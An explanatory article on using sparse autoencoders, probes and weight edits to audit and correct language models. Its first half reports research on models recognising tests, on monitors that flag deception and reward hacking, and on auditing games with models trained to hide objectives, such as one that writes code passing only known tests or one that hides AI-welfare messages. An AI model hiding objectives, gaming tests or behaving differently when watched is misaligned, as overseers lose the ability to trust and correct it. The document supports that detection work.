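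The features also predicted the unedited model's behaviour poorly, separating good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance across 1,000 replies from the early snapshot. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet's good behaviour depends partly on recognizing tests, which seems about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

Another method in the card, called logit diff amplification, supports the first part of this conclusion without using the SAE. It exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token:

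$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

If the old model gives a token a score of 2 and the new one gives it 3, setting α to 1 raises the score to 4. When the team amplified the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 this way, the model pointed out tests sooner and more often.

Anthropic published the labels and index numbers of the main features, a few texts that activate them, the tokens they promote, and excerpts from edited runs. Anyone can write new honeypots and count how often the public model remarks on being tested. But outsiders don't have the SAE that contains feature 462980, labelled "fake or suspicious content". They can't run other texts through it, repeat the edits, or find out which features the team looked at and set aside. Without the kind of access that embedded evaluators might get, they have to rely on Anthropic's interpretation.

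In 2026 Anthropic used the method to look for concealment. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the SAE's features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged some of them using features for deception, reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and evaluation awareness. A feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" could be active because the model is hiding something or because it is writing a story about a burglar, so someone still has to read the flagged transcripts.

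### Ordinary probes detect known problems better

Monitoring transcripts for deception means looking for an already named concept, and a linear probe is a simpler tool for this than a feature catalogue. A probe scores activations much as a labelled direction does, but its weights are learned from labelled examples and it needs no SAE.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two approaches detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. They used Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. To make the task harder, they hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. They then tested the probes on other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless variations that weren't in the training prompts.

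| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| All activations | Almost perfect, including on the new prompts |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 SAE features | Fitted the training prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones |
| The SAE's reconstruction of the activations | Clearly worse than all activations on the new prompts |

The team had expected the opposite on the new prompts, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

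Splitting the activations into features and error helps explain the result. If $w$ is the probe's list of weights, its score for an input (leaving out a constant) is

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot \text{error}$$

A probe on the reconstruction doesn't receive the error term, and a probe on 20 features also loses most of the sum. Only the ordinary probe can use any evidence of harmful intent that is in the error, and the 20-feature probe also misses most of any evidence spread thinly over hundreds of features.

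The SAE did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless prompts had different formatting, such as brackets at the end, which a probe could have learned instead of harmful intent. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on that kind of problem with simple methods that don't use an SAE. SAE probes also failed to beat ordinary ones in their main experiment, which covered 113 classification tasks. After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though the company later built Gemma Scope 2.

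Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that the experiment tested something else. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because relying on a few concepts doesn't guarantee that a classifier generalizes better. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind team, replied that the size of the gap was still evidence against SAEs. Either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or the SAE failed to find it, and both possibilities are a problem for an auditor.

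### Searching for unknown problems

A probe can't find a problem that nobody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this limit to explain why SAEs do well on some tasks and badly on others. SAEs do worse than other methods when a person supplies the concept, as in detecting harmful intent or making a model more flattering. They do well when the task is to find the concept, as when a researcher asks which concepts predict that people will click on a headline.

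Nanda largely agrees that discovery is where SAEs have been useful. Marks thinks that unanticipated problems account for only about 35% of the value of interpretability. He cares more about cases where no data can separate good behaviour from bad. For example, a model that gives the answers it represents as true and a model that gives the answers people already believe will respond identically whenever those people are right. If nobody can tell when people are wrong, the examples needed for a probe can't be collected, but an auditor might still be able to distinguish the two mechanisms inside the model. Another commenter doubts that such cases would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

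*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known test of whether auditors can discover a hidden problem in a model. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it had learned would get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Reward models have flaws that a model can exploit. The researchers taught the model about such flaws through invented documents, trained it to exploit some of them, and trained it not to reveal its objective. Four teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

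*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. This is good evidence that access helps, but we can't tell how much the SAE contributed, because every team that could use an SAE could also search the documents in which the fault originated. Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning and doesn't need the model's activations, was a good alternative to the SAE in this audit. He took this as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realized. An auditor who has the training data should probably search it before training an SAE.

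*AuditBench* tests each set of tools separately. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent did this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

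| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes many openings for plain text, and the target continues them | 58.0% |
| Another model writes many prompts, and the target produces the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Another model writes many prompts and the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

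The SAE gave little benefit for any type of model. It did help with one hidden behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each. Another model cheats by writing code that passes only the known tests. The SAE found a relevant feature, for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and never found the cheating.

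This result is evidence against trying to identify a fault just by reading a list of active features. It is weaker evidence against the full procedure, because the test left out most of its steps. The agent received the 50 strongest features at selected tokens of 50 generic prompts, but it had no harmless cases for comparison and could not edit the features. Wang and colleagues probably would not have found the toxic persona that way. The agent was also a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

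### What a clean result is worth

If an audit finds no suspicious feature, the fault may have been inactive during the audit. One of the *AuditBench* models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so prompts from other people may produce no unusual activity. No interpretability tool helped the auditing agent discover this behaviour. Another model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the task appears to be producing training data for other models.

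The fault may also have activated a feature whose label nobody would suspect, such as "explanatory content", or it may have been in the reconstruction error, which DeepMind's results suggest can contain evidence of harmful intent. A comparison with an earlier version of the model can also miss a fault that both versions share, because the features behind it won't have changed.

Wu and Che try to show what a feature catalogue misses. They trained a shared list of 65,536 features on four open models together, so that labels written once could be reused in later audits. They then fitted a fifth model to these features and trained a second SAE on what the features failed to reconstruct. To test this, they planted objectives in Mistral and Qwen, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The second SAE ranked the planted objective first in all six runs. For Mistral, they also tried an ordinary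 SAE and a method that compares pairs of models, but neither matched this result.

The shared list left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained, and 73% in Qwen's, which leaves a lot for the second SAE to explain. The second SAE also finds only what makes a model different from the other four. If all five models tended to flatter users, that tendency would probably appear in the shared list and look normal. The second SAE can also find differences that may not be hidden objectives. In an unmodified Qwen, it found a group of features for emergency powers and restrictions on the media. Changing them shifted how Qwen wrote about law and order, but Wu and Che present this as a difference from the other models on those prompts, not as a hidden objective.

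How reassuring a clean result should be depends on how often the audit finds faults that are there. Let $p$ be the probability of a fault before the audit and $s$ the share of such faults that the audit detects. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{fault, given a clean result}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If the probability of a fault before the audit ($p$) is 10% and the audit detects 50% of faults ($s$), which was the SAE's success rate in its best case in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault only to 5.3%. If the audit detected 90% of faults, a clean result would lower it to 1.1%.

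Nobody knows $s$ for the faults that worry people most. An auditor can estimate it by planting similar faults in copies of the model and asking colleagues who don't know about them to run the same audit. The estimate may be too high, because faults planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, as Sheshadri and colleagues warn.

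## Changing a model through its catalogued features

Once an audit has tied a fault to a feature, a developer can try to correct the fault by changing that feature. Editing the model's activations requires only the feature's decoder direction. Using a catalogue to edit the weights is harder, because features describe activations and the weights contain no separate part for each feature.

### The basic operations

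Let $h$ be the model's activations at one place for one token, $d_i$ the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ the feature's strength. The simplest edit adds a fixed multiple $a$ of the direction:

$$h' = h + a\,d_i$$

Clamping sets the feature to a chosen strength $c$ instead:

$$h' = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

The activations already contain $f_i d_i$, so the edit adds only the difference. In the invented SAE with five features, feature 1 had a strength of 2 and the direction (1, 0, 0), so holding it at 20 added 18 to the first activation. Ablating a feature means clamping it to zero, which gives $h' = h - f_i d_i$.

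A developer who wants to weaken a feature without removing it can multiply its strength by a factor $\alpha$. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies models that control robots, uses this version:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,f_i\,d_i$$

The edits differ most in their effect on tokens where the feature is inactive. The table gives the multiple of $d_i$ that each edit adds.

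| Edit | Feature inactive | Feature at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add, with a = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clamp to c = 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Ablate | 0 | −5 |
| Scale by α = 0.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

Ablation and scaling do not change tokens where the feature is inactive, while adding and clamping can change every token. Templeton and colleagues clamped features for every input and at every token, which helps explain why the Golden Gate Bridge kept turning up in answers about other things. They suspect that useful edits often need strengths far outside the normal range because a feature in ordinary text is usually active together with several related ones, and an edit that changes only one has to make up for the others.

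All these formulas use a feature's decoder direction rather than its encoder weights. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) explains that the encoder detects when a feature is present, so its weights may reflect whatever separates that feature from others. In the earlier example of absorption, the "starts with S" feature had the decoder direction (1, 0) but the encoder weights (1, −1). Adding the encoder weights would push the model towards words that start with S but away from "short".

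How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to whether it is worth ablating. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues found that the effect of ablating a feature had a correlation of only 0.12 with the feature's activation strength, but about 0.81 with its attribution, a quick estimate of its contribution to an answer. A developer can therefore use attribution to shortlist features, then ablate them one by one.

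### Why the edit leaves the reconstruction error in place

If we change a feature's strength and let the SAE rebuild the activations from its list of features, the rebuilt activations lack everything the SAE failed to capture.

In the invented example, the activations were (3.2, 3.9, 4.0) and the reconstruction was (3, 4, 4), leaving an error of (0.2, −0.1, 0). Feature 2 had a strength of 5 and the direction $d_2$ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Subtracting $5\,d_2$ from the activations gives (3.2, 0.9, 0), which keeps the error. Rebuilding the activations without feature 2 gives (3, 1, 0), which drops it. The error is small here, but it was far larger in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

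Rebuilding the activations would alter the model's behaviour even if the developer changed no feature. The difference formula leaves the activations unchanged when $c$ equals $f_i$, so any change in behaviour must come from the change to the feature. This matters both for testing an explanation and for fixing a fault.

The drawback is that ablating every feature labelled "flattery" does nothing to flattery that the SAE failed to represent.

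### Copying features from another prompt

Instead of choosing a strength by hand, a developer can copy it from a prompt on which the model behaves as intended. If $g_i$ is the feature's strength in that other prompt and $S$ is the set of features to copy, then

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} (g_i - f_i)\,d_i$$

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test of such swaps on subject-verb agreement, with five features swapped at a time. A swap succeeded if copying from a prompt that called for the other verb form changed the model's preference, while copying from a control prompt did not. With one set of features, the success rate was 32% in Pythia-1.4B, 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In GPT-2 it ranged from 3% to 18% depending on the random seed, and with another set of features it was zero for every seed. The control swaps almost never changed the preferred verb form, so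 nearly all the failures were swaps that should have changed it but did not.

Swaps worked much better in *Editing the Goal* (2026), which tested them on π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In simulation, swapping the features of one word in an early layer made the robot carry out a different instruction. Edits to the instruction's tokens worked up to layer 6 if the word described a location, but only up to layer 2 if it named an object. Edits that also covered the camera tokens worked up to layer 13, presumably because the earlier layers had already passed information about the word to those tokens.

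But a plain difference vector, which is one instruction's activations minus the other's and needs no SAE, redirected the robot just as well. In this case the features described what the edit changed but did not make it more effective.

Templeton and colleagues compared features with difference vectors for seven concepts, calculating most of the vectors from one or two texts with the concept and one or two without. For two concepts the vector steered Sonnet about as well as the feature, and for the other five, including secrecy and flattery, only the feature worked. However, they had picked features that they already knew worked, and they expected that vectors from more examples might do as well or better. For a developer who can collect examples, this is weak evidence for using an SAE.

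### Removing an unwanted cue

A model sometimes relies on information it should ignore. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SHIFT to correct this in classifiers. SHIFT identifies the features that contribute to a classifier's decisions. A person then judges which of these are irrelevant to the task, and SHIFT ablates them.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes a test on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The classifier has to predict each person's profession without using gender as a cue. If nearly all the nurses in the training data were women, for example, a classifier could score well by looking for the word "she". SHIFT made the classifier less dependent on gender than the alternatives did, and most of the improvement came from the ablation step. Replacing the general SAE with one specialized in the subject improved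 the result further, because its additional features captured some of what the general SAE left in the reconstruction error.

To retrain the classifier, a developer would normally need counterexamples, such as biographies of male nurses. SHIFT only needs someone who can recognize a feature for gender. This could be valuable where counterexamples are rare or impossible to collect, the situation Marks later said he cared about most. But SHIFT would not remove a gender cue that is spread over features whose labels seem unrelated to gender.

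The simpler methods that Kantamneni and colleagues tested in 2025 can also spot unwanted cues, but the developer would still have to remove them.

### Making a model forget a concept

Unlearning is the attempt to stop a model from producing something it learned in training, such as a certain kind of image. With an SAE, a developer finds the features for the unwanted concept and suppresses them. Some methods push these features below zero, because setting them to zero may not be enough if other features also carry the concept.

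Pushing against a direction everywhere would also disturb outputs that have nothing to do with the concept. Newer methods make the edit depend on the input. Baker describes how SAeUron, a 2025 method for image generators, edits a patch of an image only where a feature for the concept exceeds a threshold. Baker's own method, ESSI, has no threshold but makes the size of the edit depend on the feature's strength:

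$$f_i' = \gamma\, m_i\, f_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the feature's average strength in images of the concept, and $\gamma$ is zero or negative. If $m_i$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −4, a feature at strength 3 changes to −6, so the edit subtracts $9\,d_i$. Where the feature is inactive, the formula gives zero and the patch is unchanged.

To choose $\gamma$, Baker trains an ordinary classifier to detect the concept in the full activations. The system then looks for the weakest edit that leaves the concept detectable in at most 5% of the patches where the classifier originally found it. Because the classifier also uses information outside the chosen features, it can detect what remains when an edit removes only part of the concept. But the check covers only one block of the network. Baker warns that later blocks or the text prompt can bring the concept back, so the edit's success has to be judged on finished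 images.

ESSI can also insert a concept by adding that concept's decoder directions. To replace a dog with a cat in a generated image, ESSI adds the cat directions only to the patches the dog occupies. It uses the weakest strength at which a classifier labels at least 95% of such patches as a cat.

A threshold like SAeUron's reduces side effects but misses some occurrences of the concept. For the invented feature that was wrong 92% of the time, a threshold would spare nearly all the unrelated tokens but leave 40 of the concept's 100 occurrences untouched. A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a nerve agent might prefer to edit without a threshold and accept the side effects. For a milder fault, such as overuse of a phrase, the threshold is better.

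Both methods are activation edits, so the concept is still in the weights.

### Editing how concepts combine

A list of active features may not record how the concepts in a sentence relate to each other. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" as the sum of one direction for each word, "dogs chase cats" would produce the same activations. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models instead store pairs of a filler, such as "cats", and a role, such as "subject".

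In their simplest example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent the letters A, B and C, so the pair CA becomes (3, 1). The first number is for the letter in first place and the second is for the letter in second place. Subtracting (3, 0), or "C in first place", and adding (2, 0), or "B in first place", changes CA to BA, which is (2, 1).

A real model's activations don't line up this neatly, so the researchers learn the vectors. Their method, DISCOVER, gives every filler and every role its own list of numbers. It multiplies each number in the filler's list by each number in the role's list (the tensor product, written $\otimes$), and a learned matrix $M$ converts the products into a vector of the right length. Training adjusts all these numbers until the sum of the pairs, plus a constant, comes close to the language model's activations. An edit then replaces one pair with another:

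$$h' = h - M(\text{old filler} \otimes \text{old role}) + M(\text{new filler} \otimes \text{new role})$$

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 100 trials of each, in tasks covering arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. On average, 90.3% of the edits changed the model's answer as intended. For example, the model should answer −14 when given −2 + 3 × −4, and −34 after an edit that replaces the 3 with an 8. Edits of that kind worked 97.8% of the time. In a task that asked for a sentence in the present tense, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase worked 89.2%.

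The team checked whether these edits changed the grammar and not just the word order. Moving an adjective from the fifth word to the eighth might take it from a phrase about the subject into the object in one sentence, but from the object into a phrase about the object in another. An edit calculated for the right kind of sentence worked in 94% to 100% of cases, while one calculated for the other kind, with the same change in word order, worked in 0% to 61%. So the edits depend on sentence structure, though more clearly for some constructions than for others.

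The full procedure changed activations at every layer and at every later token that should contain information about the edited word. When the team changed only the word's own activations, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving it to another role worked much less often. A catalogue entry that describes a feature at one layer and one token would therefore be a poor basis for editing sentence structure.

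The 90.3% is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The prompts followed templates, and the researchers knew the structure of each task and told DISCOVER which roles to look for. An auditor checking a model for flattery has no comparable list of roles. The researchers also trained a separate version for each task and each layer, and the experiments on this one model took over 3,000 GPU-hours.

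### Turning an ablation into a weight edit

To make an ablation permanent, a developer can change the weights that produce the activations, so that the layer can no longer write anything along the feature's direction. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and $d$ is a unit vector, meaning that its length is 1. The new weights are

$$W' = (I - d\,d^{\mathsf T})\,W$$

$I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, and $d\,d^{\mathsf T}$ picks out the part of a vector that lies along $d$. The edited layer therefore outputs what it did before, minus the part along $d$.

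Suppose a feature's direction $d$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the layer's output is (5, 0). The amount along $d$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The edit subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and the output becomes (3.2, −2.4). Nothing is left along $d$, because 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. But the edit has also changed the first coordinate from 5 to 3.2 and the second from 0 to −2.4. If later layers use the first coordinate for something else, they now receive a weaker signal, which is one reason edits affect more than the feature they target.

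The new weights don't have quite the same effect as ablating an SAE feature. In the example with three activations, feature 2 has a strength of 5, so ablation subtracts $5\,d_2$. The weight edit would remove the activations' entire component along $d_2$, which is 5.54 because the constant $b$ and the reconstruction error also contribute to it.

Ablation and the weight edit differ more when the feature is inactive. Ablation then does nothing, while the weight edit still removes whatever lies along the feature's direction. No fixed matrix can reproduce ablation exactly, because the ReLU in the encoder switches the feature on and off depending on the input. An ablation made permanent through a weight edit no longer depends on the input in this way, and unlearning methods use that dependence to limit side effects.

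A developer who wants to keep a direction out of the residual stream also has to edit every matrix that writes to the stream and any constant that a layer adds to its output. Otherwise, a later layer may write the direction back. Simple steering is easier to make permanent, because adding $a\,d_i$ to a layer's constant has exactly the same effect as adding it to the layer's output on every run.

### Scaling the weights of a classifier

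Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, turns SAE features into lasting edits by another route, which allows a developer to weaken or strengthen a feature by degrees. The main test used ResNet-18, an image classifier, and an SAE that Flovik trained on the activations just before its final layer. That layer gives each class a score by multiplying every activation $x_j$ by a weight $w_{ij}$ and adding up the results. To suppress a feature, SALVE shrinks the weights on the activations that make up the feature's direction:

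$$w_{ij}' = w_{ij} \cdot \max(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|)$$

Here $c_j$ is the $j$-th number in the decoder direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the feature.

In this example, the direction is again (0.6, 0.8), the class "church" has weights of (2, 1), and the activations are (3, 4). The church score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the weights become 1.4 and 0.6, and the score drops to 6.6. The score reaches zero when $\alpha$ is about 1.67. Flovik uses this threshold to measure how heavily a class relies on a feature.

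Suppressing the feature most closely linked to churches cut the model's accuracy on churches to almost zero but had little effect on other classes. After the edit, the model labelled a picture containing both a church and a golf ball as "golf ball" instead of "church".

Suppressing a feature for towers had less predictable effects. The model became worse at recognizing petrol pumps, some of which are shaped like columns, and slightly better at recognizing chain saws. Its recognition of churches remained largely intact, and Flovik suggests that the model can still identify them by other cues, such as stained glass. A developer who had only the label "tower" would probably have expected the edit to impair recognition of churches.

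SALVE was about as accurate at suppressing a class as two other methods. One was a version of ROME, the method for rewriting single facts, that Flovik adapted to images. The other was an activation edit that used the same SAE features. SALVE's advantages are that its edit is permanent, adds no computation when the model runs, and comes with a measure of how much a class depends on a feature.

The setting was also easy, because the edited layer is the last in the network, so no later layers can amplify a side effect, and because most classes had one dominant feature. When Flovik tried CIFAR-100, a dataset whose 100 classes share more features, the effects on other classes were larger, though still limited. A language model may have dozens of layers after the edited one, and its behaviours rarely have their own output, as the class "church" does.

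### Using features to choose which layers to edit

Features can also help select which layers of a model to edit, while fine-tuning determines the edit itself. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) tried this on a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*. They first trained the model on 3,865 number theory problems using LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. They then subtracted the old weights from the new ones to get a weight change, $\Delta W$, which they could add to the original model only in selected layers.

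They used Gemma Scope 2 to choose the layers, dividing each feature's average strength on number theory by its average strength on other subjects. A layer's score was the highest ratio among its features, and 14 of the 34 layers scored at least 4.

They also tried filtering the change to keep only the part of $\Delta W$ that lies along the decoder directions of number-theory features. For example, if a change would add (5, 0) to a layer's output and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the filter keeps (1.8, 2.4), which is the part that an ablation would remove.

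| Weight change | Number theory | Algebra | Subjects with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 61.3% | – |
| Whole change, all 34 layers | 30.0% | 58.1% | 0 of 7 |
| Filtered change, the 14 chosen layers | 33.9% | 62.1% | 0 of 7 |
| Whole change, the 14 chosen layers | 39.4% | 67.0% | 5 of 7 |

The filter kept about 2.1% of the change's size with 16,384 features per layer, and about 3.5% with 262,144. Neither version produced a significant gain in any subject. Lei and colleagues conclude that researchers can use SAEs to find where to edit but should not use them to choose what to insert. They attribute the poor results to a mismatch between features, which describe activations, and fine-tuning, which changes weights.

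Much of the loss might simply come from using so few directions. The filters used at most three at a time, while this model's activations have 2,560 dimensions. A random weight change filtered through any three directions would keep about $\sqrt{3/2560}$, or 3.4%, of its size. The result shows that three features are too few to carry what the model learned from fine-tuning, but a filter with hundreds of features might still work.

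The evidence for choosing layers by their features is promising but fragile. The gain didn't depend on finding exactly the right strength, since the edited model scored between 37.8% and 39.4% in number theory when the team varied the multiplier from 0.7 to 1.1. But when the team raised the cut-off for choosing layers from 4 to 4.5, which removed three layers, none of the gains remained significant. The main comparison of layer choices includes a hand-picked block of middle layers, which brought significant gains in three subjects, but it doesn't include a random set of 14 layers.

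The team tried more than 30 configurations and seems to have compared them on the same problems it used for the final scores, so the best one's score is probably somewhat inflated. The fine-tuning was also a weak baseline. Training on number theory and applying the whole change in every layer barely improved performance on number theory, which suggests that a better training run might have closed the gap without an SAE.

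This method still requires training, because someone has to fine-tune the model to produce the change. Lei and colleagues reported that this took about four GPU-hours, or $16, and found that the choice of data mattered more than the amount. A change produced by training on 20,000 problems from mixed subjects had almost no effect on number theory. Combining two changes was also risky. When they added one for number theory and one for counting and probability, both at full strength, the model's algebra score fell from 61.3% to about 50%.

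## Editing weights directly without a feature catalogue

A developer doesn't need a catalogue to edit a model's weights. Some methods calculate the change with a formula. Since November 2026, several groups have also used a frontier language model to read another network's weights and write the change. Both approaches compete with edits derived from features.

### Rewriting a single fact

The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It replaces one fact, for example by making a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

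*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) lists ROME and its successor MEMIT among the methods that treat MLP blocks as stores of keys and values. The key, $k$, is a block's neuron activations. The block multiplies it by a weight matrix, $W$, to produce the value, $Wk$. At the end of "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the tower and the value adds facts about it, such as its location, to the residual stream.

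To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model lost the right answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. MLP blocks in the middle layers had a large effect at the subject's last token. ROME uses gradient descent to find a new value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Rome", then changes the weights so that the tower's key $k^*$ produces this value:

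$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\mathsf T}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\mathsf T}k^*}$$

$C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse directs the change away from common ones.

Suppose a layer doubles a key's first number and leaves the second unchanged. The key (1, 1) gives the value (2, 1), but the developer wants (4, 1). If $C$ is the identity matrix, ROME adds the sum of the key's two numbers to the first output. The key (1, 1) now gives (4, 1), and the perpendicular key (1, −1) still gives (2, −1). But the edit also unintentionally changes the value for the key (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (3, 0).

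MEMIT, also from 2022, can insert thousands of facts at once. It collects their keys in a matrix $K$ and the required changes to their values in a matrix $R$, and adds $R K^{\mathsf T}(\lambda C + K K^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$ to the weights. A larger $\lambda$ preserves existing associations better but stores new ones less accurately. MEMIT also divides the change among several layers.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing, which had seemed to justify ROME's choice of layer, was almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. The study edited facts at different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing results for the same fact. Tracing shows where restoring an activation recovers an answer, but an edit only has to override what later layers receive, and it may be able to do that from a different layer.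 The same caution applies to choosing layers by their features, as Lei and colleagues did, which makes it more serious that their comparison didn't include a random set of layers.

Tests of edited facts have also been too easy. They typically check whether the model gives the new fact in response to the original wording and paraphrases, and whether other facts have stayed the same. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (October 2025) added prompts for which the new answer would be wrong, and found that leading methods often failed on simple negations. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is not in the city of" with "Rome". The paper concludes that edits probably exploit a shortcut between the subject and the target word instead of changing what the model knows.

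ROME's design makes this failure unsurprising. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Tower" can't depend on a "not" that comes later. The edited layer adds the same value in both sentences, and later layers have to process the negation. The same is true of facts the model learned in training, so a fair comparison would measure how often the unedited model completes the negated sentence with "Paris".

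### Letting a language model write the edit

According to Hindustan Times, the MIT student Rikiya Takehi and his collaborators published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post about a more flexible method, on 2 November 2026. The post describes eight experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read, repaired or wrote the weights of much smaller networks. Astra received the weights as rows of numbers and its instructions in plain English, and it could not use gradient descent.

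The tools Astra had besides the weights varied widely between experiments. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite Matthew Honnibal's criticism that only three of the experiments relied on raw weights alone. Astra had Python in every experiment on a language model, and in the most publicized one it could also run the model. The table shows some of the results. Kundu (2026) summarizes most of them in *Same Fix, Different Weights* before trying to replicate them.

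| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the games that four small networks play | Weights as text | 4 of 4 correct |
| Repair a car controller with 171,664 weights | Weights as text, one reply | Changed 3.5% of the weights; the car succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes |
| Say which of two small language models is sycophantic | Weights and Python | 0 of 4 attempts correct |
| The same | Also the models' attention patterns on prompts that Astra wrote | Correct for all 3 pairs |
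| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | Weights, Python and 50 batches of practice problems | Score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The car had been driving into a ramp and stalling. Astra's edit worked, but such a repair may replace a controller's strategy instead of correcting a mistake in it. Kundu had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 repair two other controllers, and their success rates rose from 0% to 100% and from 0% to 85.6%. Both edited networks implemented textbook controllers. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) mentions Lehmann's observation that Astra rebuilt the policies of game-playing networks it was asked to repair, while Opus 5.5 made small edits.

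Weights written from scratch can also be fragile. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) had language models write networks for unpublished games. A single early training update removed most of the networks' success, and so did random weight changes of the same size. Lehmann's result doesn't show that edits to trained networks are equally fragile, but if they are, the next round of fine-tuning would remove them.

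### Several fixes for the same fault

The mathematics result attracted the most attention. Astra changed 131,072 of Qwen's weights, or 0.016%, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose sixfold. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

Before the edit, Qwen had mostly been failing to finish its answers. In thinking mode, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, Qwen would repeat phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. It reached that limit on 93% of its answers before the edit and on 33% afterwards. A second model, Gemma 3 270M, rarely gets stuck in loops, and Astra didn't improve its mathematics.

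*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that unedited Qwen scored 41.0% with thinking mode switched off. The test settings differ somewhat, but switching off thinking mode was evidently enough to get most of the gain from editing.

Kundu's summary describes Astra as subtracting a direction that the model uses when it loops. Syed examined the edited weights and found something stranger. In 64 columns of one matrix in each of layers 15 and 19, Astra had made the change

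$$W' = W - 6\,u\,u^{\mathsf T}W$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1. Subtracting $u\,u^{\mathsf T}W$ once would remove whatever these neurons write along $u$, as in the permanent ablation described earlier. Subtracting it six times multiplies that part by −5, so an output of 0.1 along $u$ becomes −0.5. Astra's edit therefore reverses the signal and makes it stronger.

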